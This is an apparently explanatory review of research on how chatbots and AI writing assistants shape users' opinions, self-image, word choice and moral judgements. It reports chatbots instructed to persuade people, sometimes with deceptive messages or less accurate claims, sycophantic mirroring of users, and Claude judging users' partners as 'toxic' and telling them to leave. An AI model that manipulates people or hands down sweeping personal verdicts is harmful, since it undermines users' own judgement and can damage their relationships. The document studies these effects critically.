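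The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others about it right after. Neither reduced the shift. "Nothing helped", Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of participants who had the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

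Warnings may work better in conversation than with autocomplete suggestions. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes experiments in which some people read a general warning before talking to a model that tried to change their minds, and concludes that the warning gave some protection. One possible reason is that a warned person can treat a chatbot's arguments as coming from an opponent, which is harder to do with a suggestion that completes their own sentence.

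The second experiment meets part of the standard for showing that people changed an opinion they already held, because it measured their opinions before and after. But neither experiment tested whether the new opinions lasted for weeks, so the writers may have returned to their earlier opinions soon after the survey.

### How suggestions could change a mind

Williams-Ceci offered Dolan three possible explanations. Suppose someone who is unsure about the death penalty accepts a sentence saying that it violates the American constitution. The first explanation is cognitive dissonance, in which the writer may feel uncomfortable at having written something they don't believe, and resolve the discomfort by believing it. According to self-perception theory, the second, people partly work out their opinions by observing their own behaviour, so the writer may reason that anyone who wrote such a sentence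 must oppose the death penalty. The third is biased scanning, in which the task brings arguments for one side to mind and the writer remembers these when answering the survey.

The first two explanations require people to have written the view themselves, while biased scanning requires only that they thought about it. Biased scanning therefore fits best with a shift in views among people who accepted none of the suggestions. But these people may still have written one-sided sentences of their own after reading the suggestions, in which case any of the three explanations could apply.

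The assistant's arguments may also have persuaded the writers. Jakesch and colleagues doubted that this was the main cause, because the assistant's influence was visible from the first sentence of the posts and didn't build up gradually. But an assistant can change the first sentence of a post simply by supplying it, so the writers' opinions might still have changed gradually.

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how writers come to adopt an assistant's suggestions. They had 19 people write about social media with a biased assistant, then interviewed them while replaying the session. Writers normally begin by searching their memory for something to say, but the assistant's suggestions appeared after a pause of a second or two and interrupted the search. One participant said, "Now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Judging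 a finished sentence also took less effort than composing one.

Participants usually accepted a suggestion if they broadly agreed with it, and some accepted suggestions that merely didn't contradict their views. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because they "weren't wrong". The essay changed direction without the participant adopting any claim that was false or that they disagreed with. Several others said they felt in control because they could always delete or edit the text later.

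This affects framing, meaning which aspects of an issue a person considers, more than it affects any particular belief. Bhat and colleagues call the habit reactive writing, and they looked for it on a larger scale in 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. When the assistant had suggested a topic, such as loneliness or cyberbullying, writers were much more likely to cover it, even in the words they typed themselves.

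That correlation probably exaggerates the assistant's influence. An autocomplete tool continues what the writer has already typed, so a person who begins a sentence about loneliness will get suggestions about loneliness. Researchers could avoid the problem by choosing at random which topics the assistant raises. The interviews are better evidence that suggestions can supply the topic, because the replay shows whether the topic or the suggestion came first. But 19 people are too few to show how often this happens.

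### A changed text or a changed mind?

People can approve a text that expresses a stronger opinion than their own. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this happens with ordinary models. In the main study, 1,501 British adults rated their agreement with political proposals from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote a paragraph based on one of these, with no instruction to favour a side. The participants edited the model's paragraph until they felt it reflected their opinion.

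About 10,000 other people read the paragraphs without knowing who or what had written them. They rated the writers of the AI-assisted versions as 4.5 points out of 100 more extreme in their politics and 7.8 points more confident. All three models produced similar distortions overall. The average distortion was about half as large when the model had a full paragraph to rewrite as when it had only a rating or a list of reasons.

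The writers edited only 23% of the AI's paragraphs, mostly in small ways. They preferred the AI's version to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of those cases they said it reflected their opinion better than what they had written.

None of this shows that the writers' own views had become more extreme. They rated the proposal before the model wrote anything, and the later judgements came from readers. Someone who rates their agreement with a rent freeze at 70 out of 100 might approve a paragraph that readers would rate at 75 without changing their own view. Or approving the paragraph might move the writer to 75, as self-perception theory would predict. Asking the writers to rate the proposal again would show whether their views had changed.

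Other results suggest that many writers accept the exaggeration to get a better text. Most disliked the idea of AI making their politics seem more extreme. Yet when Röttger and colleagues warned a new group that this tends to happen, the warning had no reliable effect on how often people edited or chose the AI's paragraphs. The team then selected paragraphs in a way that cut the exaggeration by more than half. Those paragraphs also seemed less clear and less confident, and writers preferred the AI's version in 49% of cases, down from 59%.

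The same gap between text and opinion could explain why posts in the 2023 experiment moved more than twice as far as survey answers. Counting opinions in AI-assisted posts would therefore overstate how much the writers had changed their minds.

Such texts can still affect other people's opinions. In another study, of almost 8,000 readers, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' views 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale than the writers' own paragraphs did. The advantage was 2.9 points where the AI had distorted the writer's image most, and was not significant where it had distorted it least. A model can thus help spread a stronger version of an opinion without convincing the writer of it.

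### Seeing oneself as the chatbot sees itself

Attitudinal convergence also covers how people describe themselves. *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people come to see their own personality as more like a chatbot's. In the study, 92 Americans rated themselves from 0 to 100 on 20 traits, such as "cheerful" and "selfish", chatted with GPT-4o for 5 to 15 minutes, then rated themselves again. Half chose from a list of personal topics, such as their most treasured memory, and half from a list of impersonal ones, such as why cats are popular on the internet.

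The researchers had GPT-4o fill in the same questionnaire 100 times, without assigning it a personality, and averaged its answers. They then added up the differences between each participant's ratings and GPT-4o's across all 20 traits, both before and after the chat.

After personal conversations, the total difference fell from 4.19 to 3.83, with each trait counted from 0 to 1. That is a drop of about 1.8 points per trait on the 100-point scale, or a little under a tenth of the original difference. After impersonal conversations, it fell by about 0.8 points per trait, which was not statistically significant. Across both groups, the shift was small but fairly consistent, with an average about half as large as the standard deviation of people's shifts (*d* = 0.51). In the personal group, 72% said they hadn't noticed any change in how they saw themselves.

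Li and colleagues conclude that people's self-image aligned with the chatbot's. But GPT-4o described itself in very flattering terms, so anyone who rated themselves more kindly the second time would have moved towards it, whatever the reason. The table groups 18 of the 20 traits by how GPT-4o's rating compared with people's own, averaging over both kinds of conversation. People and GPT-4o already gave themselves almost the same ratings on the other two, "trustworthy" and "sincere".

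| Traits | GPT-4o | People before | People after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight bad traits (GPT-4o lower) | 12 | 31 | 27 |
| Six good traits (GPT-4o higher) | 73 | 60 | 62 |
| Four good traits (GPT-4o lower) | 70 | 75 | 75 |

In the first two rows, self-ratings fell on all eight bad traits and rose on all six good ones, as they would if people were copying GPT-4o or simply thinking better of themselves. The last row can separate these explanations, because there alignment would mean rating oneself *less* favourably. Self-ratings moved towards GPT-4o's on two of the four traits ("loyal" and "affectionate") and away on the other two ("generous" and "organized"), in each case by no more than 2 points. This is weak evidence against a general drift towards flattering answers, which should have raised all four. But it doesn't clearly support alignment either, and the initial gaps were so small that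 alignment would have had little visible effect.

A good mood may explain the shift better than flattery does. The largest changes included falls in "hot-tempered" and "cranky" and a rise in "enthusiastic", which all depend on a person's mood at the time. Many of the personal topics were about pleasant memories, such as a proud achievement or the best gift a person had received. That could explain why the shift was larger in the personal group, and why people who shifted more also enjoyed the conversation more.

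Li and colleagues also report that people in the personal group became more alike in how they saw themselves. The average difference between two participants fell by about 5%. This could happen without any influence from GPT-4o's personality, because people also become more alike if they all rate their bad traits closer to zero. The test also treated 1,035 pairs as independent, though they came from only 46 participants, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

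Li and colleagues suggest giving different participants chatbots with different personalities, which would settle the matter. If people who spoke to a reserved, disorganised chatbot rated themselves as more reserved and disorganised, mood or flattery could not easily explain it. Li and colleagues describe the changes they found as short-term shifts and leave open whether they last.

### Chatbots that try to persuade

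The largest experiments tested chatbots that openly argue for a position. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults took part in experiments on 707 political issues with 19 language models instructed to persuade. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted about nine minutes on average.

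In these experiments, people who talked to the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved 11.8 points further towards its assigned position than a comparison group did. For the much larger GPT-4.5, the difference was 10.5 points. Both models were more persuasive in a chat than in a 200-word message, GPT-4o by 41% and GPT-4.5 by 52%. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average.

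*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a later set of experiments comparing AI with skilled people, with 18,978 conversations in total. The people included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The table shows how far each group moved people's views compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and how much further AI moved them.

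| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's own effect was therefore about 13 points. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

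Part of the effect lasts. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. In the 2026 study, 14% remained after a median of ten months, which would be a little under 2 points if the original shift was 13 points. These follow-ups are much better evidence of changed opinions than a survey taken minutes after a writing task.

Chatbots can also persuade people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour in experiments that included petitions. In the 2026 comparison with human persuaders, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

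Chatbots seem to persuade people largely through facts, or at least claims that sound like facts. In the 2025 study, models told to provide information were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. The strategies that produced more checkable claims also tended to persuade better. But that comparison covers only a handful of strategies, and the estimate of how closely claims and persuasion are linked is very imprecise.

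The 2026 study tested the idea more directly by holding the AI to human speed and length. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while the AI without these limits wrote 294 words almost instantly. With the limits, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. This shows that quantity matters, but not whether speed or length matters more. Quantity also had a drawback, since the methods that made models more persuasive in the 2025 study made their claims less accurate.

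### What about ordinary chatbots?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from systems that researchers had told to take a side. In the conversation experiments, the comparison groups either had no persuasive conversation or, in the 2026 study, chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. These experiments therefore show the effect of a persuasive chatbot, but not the effect of asking an ordinary chatbot about the same policy. An ordinary chatbot may present both sides, and the evidence on sycophancy suggests that it would often adapt to the user.

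Without hidden instructions to argue for one side, a writing assistant may do more to strengthen the opinion a person already has than to replace it. In the 2023 writing experiment, Jakesch and colleagues assigned the model a side, but at first its suggestions began to follow participants who argued strongly for the other side. To prevent this, they had to add a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. The unmodified models in the study by Röttger and colleagues had much the same effect, making writers on average seem more extreme and more confident.

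An ordinary model's own leaning could still affect its users, but the effect might be too small for experiments of the usual size to detect. In the 2023 experiment, 86% of the complete sentences the assistant suggested supported its assigned side and at most 6% supported the other, a lead of at least 80 percentage points. This produced a shift of about 0.2 standard deviations. If the effect is proportional to the lead, an ordinary assistant whose suggestions divide 55 to 45 would have a lead of 10 points and produce a shift of only 0.025. To have an 80% chance of detecting that, researchers would need about 25,000 people in each group, compared with about 400 for a shift of 0.2.

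Such a small effect could matter if millions of people used the same model. Naaman told Science News that changing 20,000 minds in Pennsylvania could be enough to swing an election. But the influence would all have to go in one direction. If chatbots mostly strengthen whatever each user already thinks, opinions would move apart and the average would barely change.

Some evidence comes from everyday use. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work indicating that conversations with general-purpose chatbots can shift people's political views. Li and colleagues' experiment also used an unmodified model, but it didn't include a chatbot with a different personality for comparison, so it can't show that the model's traits caused the change.

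### Framing alone

A chatbot could also affect opinions without stating one, by using terms or raising considerations that favour a side. For example, it might describe rent control as protection for tenants or as a restriction on landlords, while giving the same facts and recommending nothing. The biased assistants in the writing experiments changed the framing, the arguments and the conclusion together, so those experiments can't isolate the effect of framing.

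The interviews by Bhat and colleagues suggest that an assistant can set an essay's topic without changing the writer's beliefs. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports a broader change in how people write, but people can adopt a Western style of essay without adopting Western opinions.

The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues suggests that deliberate reframing is a fairly weak way to persuade people. Models told to use moral reframing, which means arguing for a position in terms of values the listener already holds, were less persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. But the models using moral reframing were still openly arguing, and people may be more receptive to a frame when nobody seems to be trying to convince them.

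Researchers could measure the effect of framing alone by having a chatbot answer the same policy question for two groups, giving both the same facts and no recommendation, and varying only the terms and the order of considerations. They would survey participants' opinions some weeks before and after, using words that favour neither version. If the two groups' opinions diverged, the framing must have been responsible. A third group using an unmodified chatbot would show which version ordinary answers resemble and how far those answers shift opinions.

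## Does the spread of words show an influence on values?

The spread of words like "delve" is weak evidence that chatbots are changing people's values. These words have almost no moral content, and people can start using a word without changing their opinions. The spread of words that imply a moral judgement would be stronger evidence, but no study seems to have checked whether chatbots are spreading them.

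The argument from words to values has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People absorb a chatbot's words through repeated exposure, without noticing.
2. Values can pass from chatbots to people in the same way.
3. Where a chatbot's words spread, its values tend to spread too.
4. Therefore, the spread of its words is an early sign of its influence on values.

Both teams that studied podcasts come close to this argument. Yakura and colleagues call changes in spoken vocabulary a possible "early indicator" of ChatGPT's effect on culture. They ask which "more consequential associations and thinking patterns" might spread through the same channel, but don't claim that any have. Anderson and colleagues describe a "seep-in" effect, in which repeated exposure makes a word part of a speaker's language even though they would not have preferred it. They consider this fairly harmless for words, but worry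 that political or social beliefs could also seep in from a badly trained or malicious model.

Neither team measured anyone's beliefs, and neither states the third premise, though the conclusion depends on it. If values merely *can* spread the way words do, the spread of the words is little reason to think that the values have spread with them.

### How people take up a word

The first premise has the most support. In the guessing game, few people noticed the chatbot's vocabulary, and most of those who did put it down to regional or personal style.

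But people may also adopt a word because they like how it sounds. Yakura and colleagues suggest that "delve" spread because it seemed articulate and authoritative. People may still have absorbed it unnoticed, since a person can be impressed by a word and forget where it came from. But someone who says "delve" to sound educated, or because it is the first word that comes to mind, need not share any of ChatGPT's views.

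Some AI-associated words are mildly evaluative, but people may adopt them without changing their values. "Boast", as in "the hotel boasts a pool", sounds like advertising, and "meticulous" praises careful work. People admired careful work before ChatGPT, though, and may now just say "meticulous" where they used to say "careful".

The method for finding these words also favours neutral ones. The Berlin team found them by having models polish existing texts. Good polishing preserves meaning, so it mostly replaces words with near-synonyms, such as "explore" with "delve". To find the words a model tends to use when judging a marriage or a government, researchers would have to prompt it for such judgements.

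People can also drop a word once they associate it with AI, as some may have done with "delve", but this is only slightly reassuring about whether they would reject a chatbot's values. "Delve" was easy to spot because it had been rare, while an opinion that millions already held would not stand out as a chatbot's. Replacing "delve" with "explore" is also easier than giving up an opinion about the death penalty, which may be tied to other beliefs about justice and the state.

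### Do opinions spread the same way?

A word can spread through repetition alone. Nobody in the guessing game needed a reason to say "mug", but opinions seem to depend more on reasons. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which a model lost more than half its persuasive effect when it was told not to use facts and evidence.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) compares a model with people who had an incentive to persuade. The model used harder words and more complex sentences, but this didn't fully explain why it was more persuasive. It also became less persuasive over successive interactions, while the human persuaders did not. In contrast, people should become more likely to use a word the more they encounter it, because each exposure makes it easier to retrieve. People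 who had resisted the model's deceptive messages were less likely to follow it later, which suggests that they were judging the source as well as the message.

Psychologists have found that people tend to rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have heard it before (the illusory truth effect). A chatbot that kept repeating a claim could therefore make it more believable without giving any reasons. But this effect doesn't apply to the spread of a word like "delve", which isn't a claim.

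People may also resist influence on their values more than on their vocabulary. Yakura and colleagues cite research showing that people readily defer to algorithms on tasks that call for competence, but resist them on matters tied to identity. They suspect that this resistance is weaker with chatbots, which speak in a uniform voice and give people few clues for judging the source. Their experiment couldn't test this because it involved word choices such as "mug" or "cup", which have no bearing on people's identity.

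To test the third premise, researchers would have to measure word uptake and attitude change in the same people, which no study of chatbots seems to have done. *Mind the Style* covers users' language, satisfaction and success at their tasks, but not their opinions. The experiments with biased writing assistants recorded which suggestions people accepted and their opinions afterwards, but not whether they later used the assistant's words elsewhere.

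Science News and Dolan report that attitudes in those experiments shifted even among people who accepted none of the suggestions. If so, opinions can change without people visibly adopting any words. Counting words could then miss real influence on values, as well as suggest influence where there is none.

Anderson and colleagues also note that training on human feedback may shape both the words a model overuses and its values, so odd vocabulary might be a warning of odd values. But this would be evidence about the model, not its users, and it would be weak. GPT-5 stopped overusing "delve", which is no reason to think its values changed.

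### Words that take a side

A defender of the argument can reply that researchers have been counting the wrong words, and that other words do frame an issue. A school that asks how to "manage the risk" of children climbing trees puts injury ahead of fun and independence. A university that calls its students "customers" suggests that its job is to satisfy them.

Suppose two sisters, Ana and Beth, agree to take turns looking after their father at weekends. After three months, Beth says she won't do it any more and gives no reason. Ana phones her every day to ask her to reconsider. The table describes these events in two ways.

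| | In the language of therapy | In the language of duty |
|---|---|---|
| Beth's refusal | "Beth has set a boundary." | "Beth has broken her promise." |
| Ana's calls | "Ana is guilt-tripping her." | "Ana is holding her to her word." |
| What seems to follow | Ana should accept the refusal. | Beth should help, or explain why she can't. |

Both descriptions fit the facts, and neither states a moral principle. But "boundary" suggests that Beth needs no excuse, while "promise" suggests that she does. If Beth describes the dispute to a chatbot and it replies that she has set a boundary, she receives a judgement along with a new word. The third premise is much more plausible for words like these than for "delve".

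The spread of words still isn't certain evidence of an influence on values. Ana can reply, "That isn't a boundary, it's selfishness", using the word while rejecting the judgement. People also choose loaded words to fit the views they already have. *Why Are You Arguing With Me?* (McMahon, 2026) gives the example of a Boston doctor's 1975 trial over an abortion, in which the prosecutor said "baby" and the defence lawyer said "fetus". The lawyers' positions determined their words, though each presumably hoped the words would influence the jury.

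An experiment could measure people's moral judgement separately from their choice of words. Some participants would discuss the sisters with a chatbot that used the word "boundary", and others with one that used "promise". Later, everyone would answer a question that used neither word, such as whether someone who has agreed to help care for a parent may stop without giving a reason. A difference between the groups would show that the chatbot's wording had changed their moral judgement, at least for a while.

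Some evidence suggests that models favour moral language. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) and *Persuasion with Large Language Models* both cite a 2024 study by Carrasco-Farre, which found that models' arguments contain more moral language than people's. But the amount varied with the instructions, and an argument written to persuade may differ from an ordinary reply.

Neither podcast study was designed to track moral or therapeutic vocabulary. Words such as "toxic" and "boundaries" were already spreading before ChatGPT through self-help books, social media and other routes, so researchers would need something like the Berlin team's synthetic controls to estimate how much chatbots have added to the spread.

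### Does sounding alike make a speaker more persuasive?

Even neutral words could indirectly affect values. If people are more easily persuaded by someone who talks as they do, a user and a chatbot that have come to share a style might also come to share opinions more readily.

Research on human speakers gives this idea limited support. *Winning Arguments* (2016) examines online discussions in which people state an opinion and others try to change it. Compared with unsuccessful replies, successful ones were more similar to the original post in stopwords, which are mostly function words, but less similar in content words. When the researchers shortened replies to control for length, the successful ones were less similar in both stopwords and content words. The difference in content words is therefore the more reliable finding, and it may mean that successful replies brought in new information.

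*Mimicry Is Presidential* (2015) links style matching in presidential debates to better polling numbers. One suggested explanation is that matching makes a candidate's points easier for viewers to process. But the candidates matched their opponents' style while trying to persuade viewers, so the result doesn't show that people are easier to persuade when someone matches their own style. Matching also doesn't always improve a conversation. McMahon cites a study in which couples who matched each other's style more showed less positive emotion when discussing a source of stress in their relationship.

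For chatbots, the most direct tests are two student theses, and neither found an advantage in imitating a person's language. *Large-scale Linguistic Mimicry* (2024), a master's thesis from the University of Chicago, reports that GPT-4 could imitate people's language about as well as people imitate each other. It also reports that arguments in a person's own style were no more effective than general ones.

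McMahon had 20 people debate six topics with GPT-4o mini, such as whether everyone should receive participation awards. The chatbot always argued against the participant's position. It copied the participant's wording and style in three debates and avoided them in the other three. Opinions moved towards the chatbot's position by an average of 5.7 points out of 100 when it copied participants and 7.2 when it didn't, a difference chance could easily explain (*p* = 0.97). Participants found the chatbot's arguments easier to understand when it copied them, but didn't trust it significantly more.

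The experiment was too small to detect anything but a large effect, and its conditions differed in more than style. The chatbot could sound different by playing an analyst who stuck to facts and evidence, but it had to reuse the participant's own words to sound similar, which left less room for new arguments. Weaker arguments could have cancelled out a real advantage from matching the participant's style.

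A language model's polish may matter more to persuasion than its resemblance to any one person. In preregistered experiments, Shin (2023) found support for the idea that writing with a model improves many features of a message at once, which makes it more persuasive to readers with different tastes.

### When users ask for a moral verdict

More direct evidence about values comes from conversations in which people ask a chatbot to judge right and wrong. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. One Claude model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest on several scales from "none" to "severe".

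One scale, "value judgment distortion potential", measured how far a user handed moral judgements over to the chatbot. The table combines the researchers' definitions with the rates in Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Level | What the user does | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Sometimes asks for the chatbot's opinion on values, but keeps the final say | about 1 in 70 |
| Moderate | Regularly relies on the chatbot to say what is right or wrong | about 1 in 210 |
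| Severe | Systematically leaves moral judgement to the chatbot | about 1 in 2,100 |

Severe cases are rare, but a very large number of people use chatbots. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day. At the rate in the table, about 48,000 of those would be severe.

The rates are approximate, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating them as precise. When people labelled a sample of conversations, more than 95% of the model's ratings came within one level of theirs. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". The screening step also missed about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

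The researchers used software to group similar conversations among the 7,883 moderate and severe cases and summarise each group, so that nobody had to read private messages. Most often, Claude judged the character of someone in the user's life. In one group of severe cases, it called people's partners "toxic", "gaslighting" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave or block them. The argument that the spread of words shows an influence on values depends on loaded words like these.

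But nearly all the users openly asked for a judgement, with questions such as "am I wrong?", so they weren't picking up these values unawares. Few disputed the answer. Sharma and colleagues describe users as accepting Claude's verdicts without reasoning independently, and some appeared to end relationships because of them. The requests also suggest that many people don't share the resistance to algorithms on personal matters.

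It is less clear whose values the verdicts expressed. If a user spends twenty messages describing a partner as controlling and then asks "is this manipulation?", the user has already suggested the answer. If Claude says yes, it may be repeating the user's view with more confidence. The scale measured how much users relied on Claude's judgement, not whether that judgement differed from their own. Some cases may therefore be sycophancy, with the chatbot adopting the user's values instead of changing them.

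The researchers also looked for signs, such as expressions of regret, that users had gone on to make judgements that conflicted with their own values. They found none in the main sample, but in 0.048% of conversations they found signs that users had adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018% they found signs that users had acted against their values. A separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations apparently did include some with signs of distorted value judgements, because the study reports that users rated such conversations less favourably than average. Users rated conversations with only the potential for distortion more favourably than average.

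The absence of regret in the main sample is poor evidence that nobody's values changed. The researchers saw each conversation on its own, so they would have missed regret that a user felt later, even if the user mentioned it to Claude in a new chat. They also didn't know what users had believed beforehand, or whether a relative or therapist would have given them the same advice.

Regret is also a particularly bad test for a change in values. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice to cut off a brother and later regrets it still has the values that make the decision look wrong. If the conversation had permanently changed those values, the decision would still look right to them and they would not regret it.

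## What happens when each side keeps adapting to the other?

When a user and a chatbot adapt to each other, a change in one affects what the other responds to next. This can happen in two loops. The conversation loop runs within one person's chats. The chatbot adjusts its reply to the user's message, and the reply influences how the user writes the next one. The training loop runs across generations of models. A model influences the way many people write, developers train a later model on some of that writing, and that model influences people in turn.

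The training loop resembles model collapse, in which models that learn repeatedly from AI-generated text lose the rarer patterns of human language. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) places the start of the training loop one step earlier, when people pick up a model's habits. Developers could limit model collapse by removing AI-generated text from their training data, but that wouldn't stop the training loop, because people with those habits would still be writing that way themselves. Yakura and colleagues likewise argue that developers can no longer use human language as an independent reference for their models.

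The effect of these feedback loops on a population depends on how the chatbot behaves. A chatbot with one default voice makes people more alike, while one that mirrors each user lets them stay different, and can push them further apart if it exaggerates what they say.

### A worked example

Suppose a scale of writing style runs from 0 (casual) to 100 (formal). Mia writes at 20, Tom writes at 60, and their chatbot starts at 80 with both of them. After each exchange, the user closes 10% of the gap between them and the chatbot closes 30%. Mia and the chatbot start 60 points apart, so after the first exchange she moves up 6 points to 26 and the chatbot moves down 18 to 62. Their gap shrinks by 40% with each exchange, and both approach 35.

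If the user closes a fraction *a* of the gap each time and the chatbot closes a fraction *b*, the user ends up covering *a* / (*a* + *b*) of the original distance. Here that is 0.1 / 0.4, or a quarter. The table shows how the end points change depending on which side moves more.

| Share of the gap closed per exchange | Mia ends at | Tom ends at | Difference between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| User 0%, chatbot 30% | 20 | 60 | 40 |
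| User 10%, chatbot 30% | 35 | 65 | 30 |
| User 30%, chatbot 10% | 65 | 75 | 10 |
| User 10%, chatbot 0% | 80 | 80 | 0 |

When the chatbot does more of the adapting, more of the difference between Mia and Tom remains. Chatbots adapt more than their users on most measures, so the second row is probably closer to real conversations than the third.

To push two users' opinions further apart, a chatbot has to exaggerate each user's position, not just mirror it. Suppose Mia's opinion on some issue is +2 and Tom's is −2, and the chatbot always answers with one and a half times the user's position. If each user moves 10% of the way toward the chatbot's answer in every exchange, Mia reaches about +3.3 after ten exchanges and Tom about −3.3. Röttger and colleagues found that AI-written paragraphs made writers seem more extreme, but did not find that the writers' own opinions became more extreme.

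A chatbot that forgets Mia between conversations starts each one at 80. If she keeps her new style each time, she ends the first long conversation at 35, the second at about 46 and the third at about 55, and eventually approaches 80. The chatbot's mirroring then only slows her move towards its default voice. In practice, she would probably slip back towards her old style between conversations.

### Many writers, one model

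*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) analyses a mathematical model that includes this pull of old habits. In it, each writer has a preferred style and settles somewhere between that style and the language model's. If all writers give the language model's style a weight of *λ*, the differences between them shrink to 1 − *λ* of their original size, so a weight of 0.5 halves them.

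If all the writers give the language model the same weight, retraining it on their text leaves exactly as much difference between them as there was without retraining. Only the style they gather around changes. The model's original style drops out, leaving a weighted average of the writers' own preferred styles. So the uniformity comes from sharing a model, whether or not it is retrained. But when Thejaswi and colleagues simulated writers who gave the model different weights, retraining reduced diversity further.

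They also considered personalised models, each retrained partly on its own user's text and partly on everyone's. If the user's own text makes up a share *ρ* of this feedback, the remaining difference is

(1 − *λ*) / (1 − *ρλ*)

With *λ* at 0.5, half the difference remains when *ρ* is 0, two-thirds when *ρ* is 0.5, and all of it when *ρ* is 1. Personalisation can therefore preserve differences but can't enlarge them, as in the example of Mia and Tom.

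In this theory, retraining only passes on what users write. But real post-training can also add preferences that few users had, as it apparently did with "underscore", so the common style could end up far from the users' average. The theory also leaves out colleagues, books and everything else that influences how people write. No one has yet estimated *λ* or *ρ* from real writers.

### A bias that grows in transit

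In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested whether a small human bias grows as it passes through an AI system and back to people. They used an image classifier rather than a chatbot.

First, 50 people looked at sets of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people gave that answer 53% of the time. The researchers then trained the classifier on these 5,000 judgements. It classified 65% of new sets as more sad.

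Next, another 50 people practised alone, choosing "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then judged 300 more sets. For each one, they gave an answer, saw the classifier's answer and could change their own. The share of their initial answers that were "more sad" rose from 51% in the first block of trials to 61% in the last. They gave these answers before seeing the classifier's answer for that set, so they had learned its bias and weren't just copying it.

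The classifier amplified the bias because the human judgements were noisy. When a picture gives little information, the safest guess is whichever answer was more common in training. After training on correct answers with 3% switched, the classifier had a bias of only 3 percentage points. After training on random answers, of which 53% were "more sad", it answered "more sad" every time. A language model could amplify a preference for a word in a similar way. If people say "mug" 53% of the time and "cup" 47%, a model that always picks the likelier word will never say "cup". Chatbots usually choose with some randomness, which weakens the effect.

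When people took the classifier's place, the bias didn't grow. A second group studied the first group's answers and then chose "more sad" 55% of the time, not significantly more often than the first group. A third group saw the second group's answers and chose "more sad" 51.5% of the time, compared with 50.6% beforehand.

Both the classifier's stronger bias and its AI label seem to have contributed to the contrast. Participants reached only 55% in the last block, whether the researchers presented the classifier as a person or presented human answers as an AI's. The label mattered most for immediate changes of mind. Participants switched after 33% of disagreements with the AI and 11% of disagreements with a person, but after 32% when they wrongly believed the person was an AI.

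The same process can also make people more accurate. When people judged the direction of moving dots, an accurate algorithm improved their judgements about as much as a biased one distorted them. Participants noticed the accurate algorithm's influence more than the biased one's. In another experiment, people saw pictures of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. Afterwards, they more often picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager.

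Glickman and Sharot describe a "snowball effect", but in their experiment the bias passed from people to a classifier and back to people only once. They didn't train a new classifier on the last group's answers, which would have shown whether the bias kept growing or levelled off. People may also correct themselves. The first group's share of "more sad" answers fell from 57% in the first block to 52% later, even though nobody was influencing them. Such corrections are more likely when people judge faces, where one answer is right, than when they choose between "mug" and "cup".

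### The lock-in hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that the training loop can trap a population in a confident false belief, because people and models count the same evidence twice. For example, a user might tell a chatbot that they suspect a river is polluted, and the developer trains the next version on such conversations. The new version says the river is probably polluted, and the user takes this as independent confirmation. The researchers also looked for signs of this loop in real use.

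In their mathematical model, the AI gives each user's belief a weight of *λ*₁, and each user gives the AI's belief a weight of *λ*₂. The outcome depends on

number of users × *λ*₁ × *λ*₂

If the product is 1 or less, everyone eventually learns the truth from their own observations. Above 1, the double-counting outgrows the new evidence and they never reach the truth. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough to push the product past 1. But Qiu and colleagues point out that people probably give each opinion less weight as a group grows, and that fact-checking also works against lock-in.

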